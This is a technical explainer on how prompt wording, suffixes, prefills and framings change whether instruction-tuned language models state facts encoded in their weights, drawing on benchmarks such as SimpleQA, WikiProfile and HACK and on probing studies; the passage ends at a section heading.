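# How Prompt Phrasing Changes Whether Instruction-Tuned Language Models State Facts They Know

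## How a language model comes to state or withhold a fact

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text. During that training, its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, come to encode many facts, such as dates, capitals and who recorded which album. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from its weights alone, without documents or a search engine. The chat assistants most people use are instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests and behave as assistants.

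An instruction-tuned model may respond to a factual question with a correct answer, a wrong answer, "I don't know", or a refusal. The outcome depends partly on the model's weights and partly on the wording of the prompt. When a model responds "I don't know" to a plain question, adding a few words to the prompt sometimes produces the correct answer, but the same words can also produce a made-up one.

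### From text to probabilities

Before a model processes any text, software cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which flattens the probabilities when high and sharpens them when low. In sampling, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Greedy decoding instead always takes the token with the highest logit.

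For any two tokens $a$ and $b$ the denominators cancel, which leaves the log-odds:

$$\ln \frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(b \mid x)} = \frac{z_a - z_b}{T}$$

So only differences between logits matter. At temperature 1, raising the difference by 1 multiplies the odds of $a$ against $b$ by about 2.7.

A full answer usually takes several tokens, and its probability is a product. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, write it for an answer $a$ of $n$ tokens to a question $q$ as

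$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

where $a_{<i}$ stands for the tokens of the answer that come before token $i$. One improbable token at the start therefore makes the whole answer improbable, even if everything after it would follow almost automatically.

Because replies are sampled, the same question can also get different replies on different runs. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked a model the same question 100 times at temperature 1 and found that answers that came up more often were more often correct. A single "I don't know" is thus weak evidence about what a model will usually reply, let alone about which facts its weights encode.

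### Base models, instruction-tuned models and the chat template

A base model, which has only been through pretraining, continues whatever text it receives. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model, responds to the same prompt with one sentence naming Bush and another giving his years in office, then stops.

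Lambert divides the further training into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model on example replies, token by token. Preference fine-tuning scores whole replies and pushes the model toward the ones people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on tasks whose results a program can check. All three change which replies are likely, and they can make the model more likely to decline to answer.

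An instruction-tuned model still only continues text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers, explains that the model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. A chat template builds this sequence by wrapping each message in markers that give its role (general directions from the system, the user's messages, the assistant's replies). For most models, the template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Two models built from the same base model can need different markers, and the wrong ones make performance drastically worse, so a careless test of phrasing can measure the effect of a faulty template instead of the phrasing.

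The template also fixes the places where someone can add words. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club (the answer is Oasis). A suffix is text added after a question like this, inside the user's message. Answer priming is a wider term for any wording that makes an answer the likely continuation, whether through related facts, worked examples or the opening words of a reply. A prefill is a set of opening words placed in the model's own turn, so that the model has to continue them.

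| Added wording | Where it stands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | After the question, in the user's message | "If you are not certain, give your best guess." |
| Answer priming with a related fact | Before the question, in the user's message | "The Boardwalk was a music venue in Manchester." |
| Prefill | At the start of the model's reply | "The band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk was" |

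These act differently. The suffix is a request, and the model can still open its reply with "I don't know". The fact about Manchester asks for nothing, but it makes Manchester bands more probable, which helps if the weights link Oasis to the club and otherwise may just produce the wrong Manchester band. The prefill takes the reply past the point where "I don't know" would normally begin. After "the Boardwalk was", a band's name is the natural next token, whether or not the model has the right one. (It could still write "not one I can identify", so a prefill doesn't guarantee an answer.)

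Reasoning models generate intermediate text, or "thinking", before they reply. According to Hugging Face, prefilling the visible reply closes the reasoning block before generation starts. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helps models recall facts, so a prefill might raise the chance of an answer but lower the chance that it is correct.

### Four reasons why the correct answer may be missing

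A model's weights may not contain the fact. Researchers call a fact encoded when some test shows that the weights contain it. If a fact isn't encoded, no wording can retrieve it, though some wordings may lead the model to guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that a guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

A model can also encode a fact but fail to recall it when asked. Recall means producing an encoded fact in answer to a question that does not contain it. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a plain-language account of the same research, Calderon and Yona (2026) contrast recall with recognition, which means picking the correct fact out of several alternatives. A model might complete a passage about Oasis with the name of the club, yet fail to name the band when given the club. Calderon and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro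 encode 95–98% of the facts in their benchmark but, without thinking, fail to recall 26–34% of them.

The model may also give no answer even though it can recall the fact. This is an abstention if the model says it does not know or cannot tell, as in "I'm not sure which band that was." It is a refusal if the model declines because it treats the request as one it should not fulfil, as in "I can't discuss that topic." The two call for different remedies, since inviting the model to guess addresses uncertainty but has no obvious bearing on a topic it treats as off limits.

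Finally, a model may give a false answer when it could have recalled the true one. For example, it may answer Blur under one wording of a question and Oasis, the correct answer, under another. A withheld fact is an encoded fact that a model could recall but does not state under a given prompt, whether it answers falsely, abstains or refuses.

A reply alone rarely shows which of these reasons applies. If a fact is missing from the weights, one model will reply that it doesn't know and another will make up an answer. The research paper behind OpenAI's post, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, reports asking an open-source model for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, with the suffix "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." Although the suffix requested a date only if the model knew it, the model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The dates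 look like guesses at a fact missing from the weights, but the model may have stored the birthday and failed to recall it.

### Attempting an answer and getting it right

Wei and colleagues supplied the bookkeeping that much later work follows. They wrote SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each, and had a second model label every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct reply is necessarily an attempt, so

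$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{attempt})$$

Over a set of questions, the first factor is the attempt rate, the share of questions to which the model gives a substantive answer, right or wrong. The second is the model's accuracy on the questions it attempts. The same equation holds for one question over many sampled replies.

A change of wording can affect either factor, and overall accuracy doesn't show which one changed. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of these questions. GPT-5 got 50.9% right and Claude Opus 4 got 19.2%, and nearly all of that gap comes from the first factor, how often each model attempted an answer. GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions and was right on 53.8% of its attempts, while Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% and was right on 54.1%. Claude Opus 4 would not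 necessarily have got 54% of the remaining questions right, because a model with any skill at abstaining skips the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

For the same reason, when one of the two factors rises, the other tends to fall. OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. Accuracy among attempted questions was therefore about 46% for the first and 24% for the second. This comparison doesn't test wording, because the models differ, but a suffix that discourages abstention could easily have a similar effect. Suppose a model attempts 40 questions out of 100 and gets 30 right, and with the suffix it attempts 80 and gets 42 right. The suffix adds 12 correct answers but raises the number of wrong ones from 10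 to 38.

The decomposition also helps explain an apparent counterexample. Calderon and colleagues compared questions worded closely after the source text with natural rephrasings of them, and found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests across 13 models. They scored each question by dividing the number of correct replies by the total number of correct and incorrect replies, which excludes abstentions. Abstentions were rare anyway, because the prompt asked only for a concise answer. The result is good evidence that ordinary rewording had little effect on the second factor for those questions, but it has almost no bearing on the first.

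How often a model attempts an answer depends on both the model and the prompt. In Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions, the prompt told models to answer only if confident and that abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer. Even so, the lowest attempt rate among 36 models was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%. In the current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, different models still lead on knowledge and restraint. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not fully correct, at 4%.

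### A worked example

Treat the start of a reply as a choice between two options, "answer" with a logit of 2 and "withhold" with a logit of 4. At temperature 1,

$$P(\text{answer}) = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^4} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2}} \approx 0.12$$

Now add a suffix that raises the difference between the two logits by 3, from −2 to +1:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} \approx 0.73$$

The suffix does not change the ranking of possible answers. If the model names Oasis in 60% of the replies that give an answer without the suffix, it does the same with the suffix. The overall chance of "Oasis" rises from about 0.07 to 0.44, and the chance of a wrong band rises from about 0.05 to 0.29, both roughly sixfold increases. Someone who sees only the correct replies might mistakenly conclude that the suffix improved the model's memory.

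A suffix that changes the logits by the same amount on two questions can have a large effect on one and almost none on the other, because its effect on the chance of answering depends heavily on the starting difference. If the difference had been −8, the same suffix would have raised the chance from 0.0003 to 0.007, a change too small to notice in a few dozen samples. If it had been +3, the chance would have risen from 0.95 to 0.998. Under greedy decoding, the suffix in the original example switches the model from never answering to always answering.

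Treating a whole reply as one of two options is a simplification, because no single token means "answer" or "withhold". A reply that opens with "I" may go on to "I don't know" or to "I believe it was Oasis", and a reply can switch between answering and withholding partway through. P(attempt) is the total probability of all replies that count as attempts under the grading rules. Haas and colleagues count a hedged reply as an attempt if it settles on one candidate, whether or not it is correct, but they don't count a reply that lists several candidates without settling on one. Jackson and colleagues add a separate label for partially correct answers, which are accurate but not detailed enough.

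Many graders also merge categories that a study of phrasing needs to keep apart. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing the content of documents in a model's weights, uses a grader whose "not attempted" label covers admissions of ignorance, refusals and replies too vague to make a factual claim. With such a label, an experimenter can see that a prompt suffix raised the attempt rate but can't tell whether the model would otherwise have admitted ignorance, refused or answered vaguely.

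## Telling a withheld fact from one the model does not know

If a model responds "I don't know" to a question but answers correctly once someone adds a suffix, it may have withheld the fact the first time. To support that claim, experimenters need a prompt that doesn't contain the answer but still leads the model to give it more often than guessing would explain. If they find no such prompt, the fact may be missing from the weights, or the weights may encode it in a form that no ordinary question retrieves.

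To test whether a model knows a fact it did not state, researchers sample many replies, reword the question, add helpful context, offer a choice of answers, or train classifiers on the model's internal activations. Multiple-choice questions and classifiers show at most that the weights encode the fact, because the experimenter supplies the answer in both.

### Sampling many replies

If a model gives the correct answer with probability $p$ in each reply, the probability that it never does so in $n$ independent replies is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.05$, this is 66% for eight replies and 5% for sixty. A handful of replies without the answer is therefore only weak evidence that the model does not know the fact.

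A correct answer among many replies can also be weak evidence that the model knows the fact. There are about 200 national capitals, so a program that named one at random would almost certainly hit the right one within 1,000 attempts. The test should therefore compare how often the correct answer and the wrong ones come up. Gekhman and colleagues put about 1,700 questions to three models and sampled 1,000 replies to each question. The correct answer appeared at least once for 44% of the questions, while greedy decoding produced it for 21%. They chose facts that are hard to guess (spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels), but still suggest that some of the difference comes from guessing.

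Sampling works badly when a model strongly favours abstention. In the earlier worked example, a logit difference of −8 gave a 0.0003 probability of answering. A thousand replies to that prompt would probably contain no answer, whether or not the weights encode the fact, so the experimenter has to change the prompt.

### Rewording, and correct answers that aren't recall

If a model answers correctly under one wording but not another, and neither wording contains the answer, the second wording seems to have made the model withhold the fact. This holds only if the model recalled the correct answer. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* that a model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because its weights encode her birthplace, or only because her name sounds Swedish.

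The PRISM method builds sets of examples that separate exact recall from heuristics and guesswork. It uses paraphrases to detect guesses. A prediction counts as confident if it is among the model's top three under at least five wordings of the question, and as a guess if it appears under only one. Heuristics are harder to detect because they can produce the same answer under every wording. For example, the model may infer a country from a person's name, choose an answer that shares a word with the subject, or complete "was born in" with "London" regardless of who the person is.

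To collect clear cases of a model relying on heuristics, the PRISM researchers invented subjects that no model could have memorised facts about. Llama 2 13B still made confident predictions about them, and the researchers kept 2,062 of these made-up facts for their dataset. Agreement across wordings is therefore not enough to show recall. To count a prediction as recall, PRISM also requires that it is correct, that no filter finds a surface cue, and that the subject's Wikipedia page has enough views for the model to have plausibly memorised the fact.

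These stricter criteria cast doubt on earlier studies of how models recall facts, which had relied on 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Saynova and colleagues found that the model probably used heuristics to complete 510 of them, and that another 365 concerned facts so obscure that the model had probably not memorised them. The distinction also seems to correspond to a difference inside the models. A small classifier given measurements of how much each layer contributed to a prediction could tell recall, heuristics, guesswork and ordinary text continuation apart with 72–78% accuracy, where chance is 25%.

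The filters make mistakes in both directions. They miss some cues, as the researchers acknowledge, and they can't tell whether the model used the cues they do find. A model may well have memorised the birthplace of someone with a Swedish name rather than guessed it from the name. Page views are also a rough guide to what a model has memorised. They may be adequate for GPT-2 XL, but Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 encodes 91% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages in their benchmark.

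The invented subjects are the most useful part of the method for studying suffixes. If a suffix leads a model to answer "Sweden" about Astrid Lindgren, the experimenter can try the same suffix with a made-up Swedish name. If the model answers "Sweden" just as often, the suffix has probably brought out a heuristic rather than a withheld fact.

### Supplying the context of the fact

A model may fail on a bare question and succeed when the prompt resembles text from its training data. Calderon and colleagues built their benchmark, WikiProfile, around this possibility. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each with ten questions. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson co-founded the Scottish band Love and Money.

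Two of the ten questions test whether a model encodes the fact. The first gives the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and asks the model to continue. The second gives the same passage but turns its last sentence into a question. Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two ask for the bassist given the band, and two ask for the band given the bassist. In each pair, one question is worded close to the article and the other is conversational. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions of those four recall questions.

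The researchers sampled eight replies to every question from 13 models, both with and without thinking, collecting over 4 million replies. A question's grade is the number of correct replies divided by the total number of correct and incorrect replies. A model counts as encoding a fact if, without thinking, its grade exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two passage questions. It recalls an encoded fact directly if, without thinking, its grade exceeds 0.5 on all four recall questions. If it meets that standard only with thinking, the fact is classed as recallable only with thinking.

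| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

All percentages are shares of the facts in the benchmark. The last two columns add up to the share of facts that a model encodes but fails to recall directly. Within the Gemma family, the larger model encodes far more facts but also has more encoded facts that it can't recall.

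Under this definition, a model fails to recall a fact if it misses any of the four questions. Among the encoded facts that GPT-5 didn't recall directly, it failed only the reversed questions (the band given the bassist) on 52%, only the direct ones on 23%, and questions in both directions on 26%. So for about three quarters of these facts, GPT-5 passed both questions in one direction, without thinking and without the passage. These are the study's best candidates for withheld facts, because the model could produce the fact under one ordinary question and not under another.

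Rare facts show a similar gap between storage and recall. GPT-5 encoded 98.4% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and directly recalled 77.8% of those it encoded. For the least-viewed fifth, it encoded 90.7% and directly recalled 52.9% of those. A model's failure to answer an obscure question is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks the fact than it might seem, at least for facts that appear on Wikipedia.

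The passage may help a model guess as well as recall. For example, the article on Love and Money names the other members and the city, which narrows the range of plausible bassists. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to discard facts that were easy to guess from the passage, and Gemma 3 1B's low score suggests that most passages don't give the answer away. But larger models also guess better, so some of the 95–98% may be inference. The researchers also couldn't inspect the commercial models' training data. They assumed it included Wikipedia, which is very likely, but *LUMOS* (2026) fairly criticizes studies of models' outputs and internal states for rarely checking what the models saw in training.

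Because the grades ignore abstentions, a model that outputs "I don't know" seven times and the correct answer once gets a perfect grade. The fact would then count as recalled on the benchmark, even though a user would rarely see it.

### Offering the answer among alternatives

Multiple-choice questions test recognition instead of recall, so they help show whether a failure comes from storage or recall. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 83.0% of the facts it encoded and the reversed questions for 74.0%. In the multiple-choice versions, it passed 86.0% and 90.7%, respectively. If the weights linked the two parts of a fact in only one direction, the reversed questions should have remained harder when the model had options to choose from. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the link works in both directions and that the difficulty lies in recall.

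The options were shuffled so that each position held the correct answer in two of the eight attempts. A model that always picked the first option would get two out of eight and fail, and one that picked at random would pass a given question only about 3% of the time. But a model that picks the most plausible option will pass whenever that option is correct.

In the benchmark's own example, a reversed question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three people from Friends Again, and one of the four options is Friends Again. Anyone could rule that option out without knowing anything about Scottish pop. If many reversed questions have such an option, that may partly explain why nine of the 13 models scored higher on them than on direct ones in multiple choice. A pass is still useful evidence, but it is much more convincing when the wrong options are as plausible as the correct one.

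### The older dispute over optimised prompts

The question of whether a prompt reveals knowledge or supplies it is older than chat assistants. In 2019, Petroni and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, with handwritten sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". They treated its score as a lower bound on how many facts it encoded, since better prompts might retrieve more. Other researchers then wrote programs to search for better prompts, using training data made up of separate facts of the same kind.

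Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced the words around the subject with strings of numbers and adjusted those numbers to make correct answers more probable, while leaving BERT's weights unchanged. BERT got 31.1% of the test facts right with handwritten prompts, 42.2% with the best earlier method and 48.6% with theirs. BERT appeared to have encoded many more facts than anyone had shown.

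But Zhong and colleagues showed that the prompts had learned something from their training facts, even though these were separate from the test facts. Researchers had assumed that this separation was enough, since where Dante was born seems to tell you nothing about where John Donne was born. Yet a simple classifier that only counted which words in a subject's name went with which answers got 24.6% of the test facts right without using a language model. It got 62.0% on questions about manufacturers, where a name like Chevrolet Impala includes the maker. Optimised prompts also drew some correct answers from a network with random weights, which can't have encoded any facts.

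Their own prompts also did better than earlier ones on the harder facts, which the controls with random weights could not predict. The prompts therefore probably retrieved some knowledge from the model and supplied some themselves, but we can't work out the proportions from the 48.6%. Two years later, *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, still discussed whether researchers should optimise prompts at all.

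This objection mostly doesn't apply to a handwritten suffix such as "give your best guess", because the suffix contains no information about the answers. It applies more when an experimenter tries hundreds of suffixes and keeps the one that scores best, particularly if the final test uses questions of the same type.

### Reading knowledge from internal activations

While a model processes a prompt, each layer computes lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from a hidden state whether a proposed answer is correct. If the probe is more accurate than the model's replies, the weights may encode facts that the model doesn't state.

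Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge in a way that makes the two comparable. For a question $q$, take every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and call the set of pairs $\Omega$. Given any method $S$ of scoring answers, the model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

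A model has perfect knowledge ($K^* = 1$) if every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. External scores use only the model's token probabilities. The researchers tried the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct when asked to judge it. The internal score is the output of a probe. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a reliably higher average $K$ than the best external score.

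One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B's candidate answers included two correct ones ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by probability of generation put "BMW" first and ordered three pairs correctly, so $K = 0.375$. P(True) ordered five correctly, and the probe all eight. But the probe's margins were small. It gave "Volvo" a 0.080 probability of being correct and "BMW Group" 0.065. Perfect knowledge in this sense requires only that every correct answer score higher than every wrong one, even if the probe rates the correct answers as probably wrong.

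The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on four types of fact. The probe beat every external score in all 12 combinations. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies roughly 49% for Mistral. Llama's small gap is due in large part to P(True), which ranked its answers much better than the other external scores did. The figures aren't a pure comparison of models, because the prompts for Llama and Mistral invited the model to output "None" if it couldn't answer, and Gemma's did not.

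For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled replies were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list of candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions. Under stricter conditions, which also required the model to assign the correct answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%. More sampling would probably have found few more correct answers, since on questions about authors, the new answers in the last 200 of Mistral's 1,000 replies accounted for only 0.3% of its total probability.

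Luck is an unlikely explanation, since the paper's counts suggest over 200 distinct wrong answers per question about spouses, and a random ranking would rarely put the right person first. The probe also doesn't seem to have simply learned to favour answers the model finds probable, because the model gave the correct answers extremely low probabilities. But the added answer was often the only candidate the model hadn't written, and the probe may have responded to that difference. A good control would add a wrong name from the same database and check that the probe doesn't rank it first.

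Even if the result holds, it shows that the model encodes a fact, not that it can recall it. The full definition of $K$ averages over all paraphrases of a question, but the experiment used one wording because of the cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a different prompt may bring out some of the knowledge that appears hidden. Until someone finds such a prompt, there is no evidence that the model could recall the fact, so "withheld" is the wrong word for it.

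### Could the probe have learned the facts itself?

A probe trained on correct and incorrect answers might learn facts from its training data, as optimised prompts did. Gekhman and colleagues' definition therefore rules out any scoring method trained on the fact it is meant to test. They removed test questions from the training set and, for marriages, made sure that no one who was the subject of a question in one set was the answer to a question in the other. They also chose relations with very many possible answers, so that common answers would help little.

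Models tend to answer correctly when they know the answer and wrongly when they don't, so a probe trained on their replies might learn to detect whether the model knows the answer. That would not help the probe choose between two answers to the same question. The researchers therefore trained it mainly on questions that the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one that the model had produced at a high temperature.

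These precautions prevent the probe from memorising the test facts, but they don't fully answer Zhong and colleagues' objection, which was about patterns shared by separate facts. The probe was trained and tested on the same four types of fact, including manufacturers, where simple word matching had worked so well on BERT's test. The researchers removed questions that contained the reference answer, but the question about the Volvo B58 remained because its reference answer was "Volvo Buses". A probe could still rank "Volvo" above "BMW" just by preferring answers that repeat a word from the question. Married couples often share a surname, which offers a similar clue.

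The probe also beat the external scores on authors and record labels, where names are much weaker clues, so shared patterns probably explain only part of the gap. Training the same probe on a network with random weights would give a better estimate of how much they explain.

A probe can score well by picking up on the wording of a prompt, even if the model has not computed the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to judge whether conclusions followed from premises. It answered yes to all 1,200 questions, and half of those answers were wrong. A probe on its hidden states scored 0.964, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. But a probe still scored 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises, which left the prompt without the information needed to answer. Most of the original probe's advantage over chance therefore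 came from the wording of the conclusions. On pairs of conclusions that used identical words in different roles, the probe without premises fell to 0.592 while the full probe scored 0.915, which is much better evidence that the model had computed the answer. For factual questions, the equivalent control would run the probe on the candidate answers without the question.

Probes may also fail when a model has stored something false. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model's hidden states looked the same whether it was recalling a true fact or a mistaken one. It also cites evidence that predictors trained on records of past answers predict whether a model is correct about as well as probes of its hidden states do. A successful probe may therefore reflect which questions tend to be easy. To show that a particular model encodes a particular fact, an experimenter also has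 to rule out that explanation.

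## Wording around the question that makes a known fact go missing

A model may reliably state a fact under one prompt but get it wrong under another that asks the same thing. Knowing how a model retrieves facts helps explain how wording could cause this.

### How a transformer looks up a fact

Almost all large language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Every token has a hidden state, and each layer updates it by adding two terms:

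$$h_{i,\ell} = h_{i,\ell-1} + \text{attention}_{i,\ell} + \text{MLP}_{i,\ell}$$

Here $h_{i,\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other tokens, but only from earlier ones. The MLP term comes from a small network that processes each token separately. The model predicts the next token from the hidden state of the last one, so if the prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", information about Beats Music has to reach "by" before the model can output "Apple".

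Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this process in two base models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They describe three steps:

1. Early layers gather information about the subject (Beats Music) at the subject's last token.
2. The relation (ownership) reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention in later layers uses the relation to extract the matching attribute (Apple) from the subject's hidden state.

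To examine the first step, they identified the vocabulary words that each hidden state made most probable. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Switching off ten consecutive MLPs in the early layers cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

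To find the order of the other two steps, the researchers blocked the last token from receiving information from chosen words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does.

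The third step selects one attribute from many. Just before extraction, the correct answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words in the subject's hidden state, but it ranked first in the update that attention then sent to the last token. Attention produced such an update in at least one layer for 68% of GPT-2's prompts, and MLPs did so for 31%.

Later work disputes which components carry out these steps. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but finds that Qwen models store factual associations more in attention. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as additive, with several mechanisms contributing to the same answer. The sequence of steps may therefore apply to newer models better than the claims about which component performs each step.

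Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that a model completes correctly, and their GPT-2 prompts appear to be the ones that Saynova and colleagues later re-examined. If so, GPT-2 probably completed many of them using heuristics, and the three steps may partly describe how a model guesses a country from a name.

### Where wording can interfere

A change of wording could disturb any of the steps. A misspelled or unusual name gives the early layers less to work with when they gather information about the subject. Text before the name can also affect this step, because the name's tokens receive information from it. Text after the name can't. A suffix therefore leaves the hidden states of a subject named in the question exactly as they were, and any effect it has must come later in the process. (If the model repeats the name in its reply, it gets a second chance to gather the information, this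 time with the suffix in view.)

The words around the subject of a question specify the relation, meaning which attribute of the subject the model should extract. "Who published" and "who wrote" refer to different attributes of the same book, and an ambiguous or unfamiliar phrasing might lead the model to extract the wrong one. Extraction also requires the last token to draw on the subject rather than on the rest of the prompt, which may be harder when the question sits inside a page of instructions.

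These are predictions based on the mechanism. Geva and colleagues did not study prompts that make a model fail, and most research on models failing to state facts they know has examined only their inputs and outputs.

### Known answers lost to a change of framing

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for wrong answers to questions that a model had already answered correctly. It called the confident ones CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, used more framings and tested whether the method separates facts a model knows from those it doesn't.

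Both studies first check whether the model knows the answer. The model sees three example questions with answers, then the test question. It answers once under greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5, and it counts as knowing the answer only if all six replies match the reference answer. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, each of three base models met this standard for about two thirds of the questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, each met it for about a third. Under 6% of questions received between one and five correct replies.

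The researchers then put a framing and a single example before each known question and checked the greedy answer. In the child-like framing from *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, the user wants help with the tricky parts of a big school project. In the student dialogue, Alice and Bob are taking a hard test that they only need to pass. Alice, the smarter of the two, asks the questions and Bob tries his best. The text includes deliberate spelling mistakes and advice to guess rather than leave a blank.

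*HACK* keeps the student dialogue and adds three groups of ten prompts each. Truthful prompts are instructions to be accurate, such as "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based." Persona prompts imitate different speakers, such as a hesitant one. Realistic prompts resemble ordinary requests for help or standard advice on prompt writing. The table gives the share of questions that each model got wrong despite knowing the answer.

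| Model | Questions | Realistic | Truthful | Persona | Student dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | TriviaQA | 3.7% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Natural Questions | 7.1% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 5.2% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 10.6% | 11.9% | 12.6% | 13.9% |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 4.9% | 4.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 9.2% | 9.7% | 12.5% | 12.3% |

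Telling the models to be truthful did not stop them from getting known facts wrong. Llama 3.1 8B could name the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt told it to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

These results don't justify blaming the instruction itself, though. The student dialogue gives the model several reasons to do badly, yet the average loss was only one or two percentage points larger than with the request for accuracy. The knowledge test also used three examples while the framings used one, and the comparison doesn't include a plain prompt with one example and no framing. Some of the loss may come from changing the examples. For some known facts, the model may also be so close to giving a different answer that almost any change to the prompt makes it do so. Consistent with this, the same model often lost different answers under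 different framings. Of all the questions lost under either of two framings, only 29–47% were lost under both.

The studies also count only the correct answers that become wrong. A framing that makes a model miss 5% of the answers it knows might also correct some of its earlier mistakes, so these figures don't measure the framing's effect on overall accuracy.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, instruction-tuned models got more known answers wrong than their base versions in all 12 comparisons. Under the child-like framing or the student dialogue, the error rates were about 2–11% for the base models and 5–20% for the tuned ones. The researchers had removed many borderline errors, including synonyms and replies that gave no answer, so these are false answers rather than abstentions. But they also gave the tuned models a different format, with "The answer is" as a prefill, so training may not explain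 the whole difference.

### How certain the models remain

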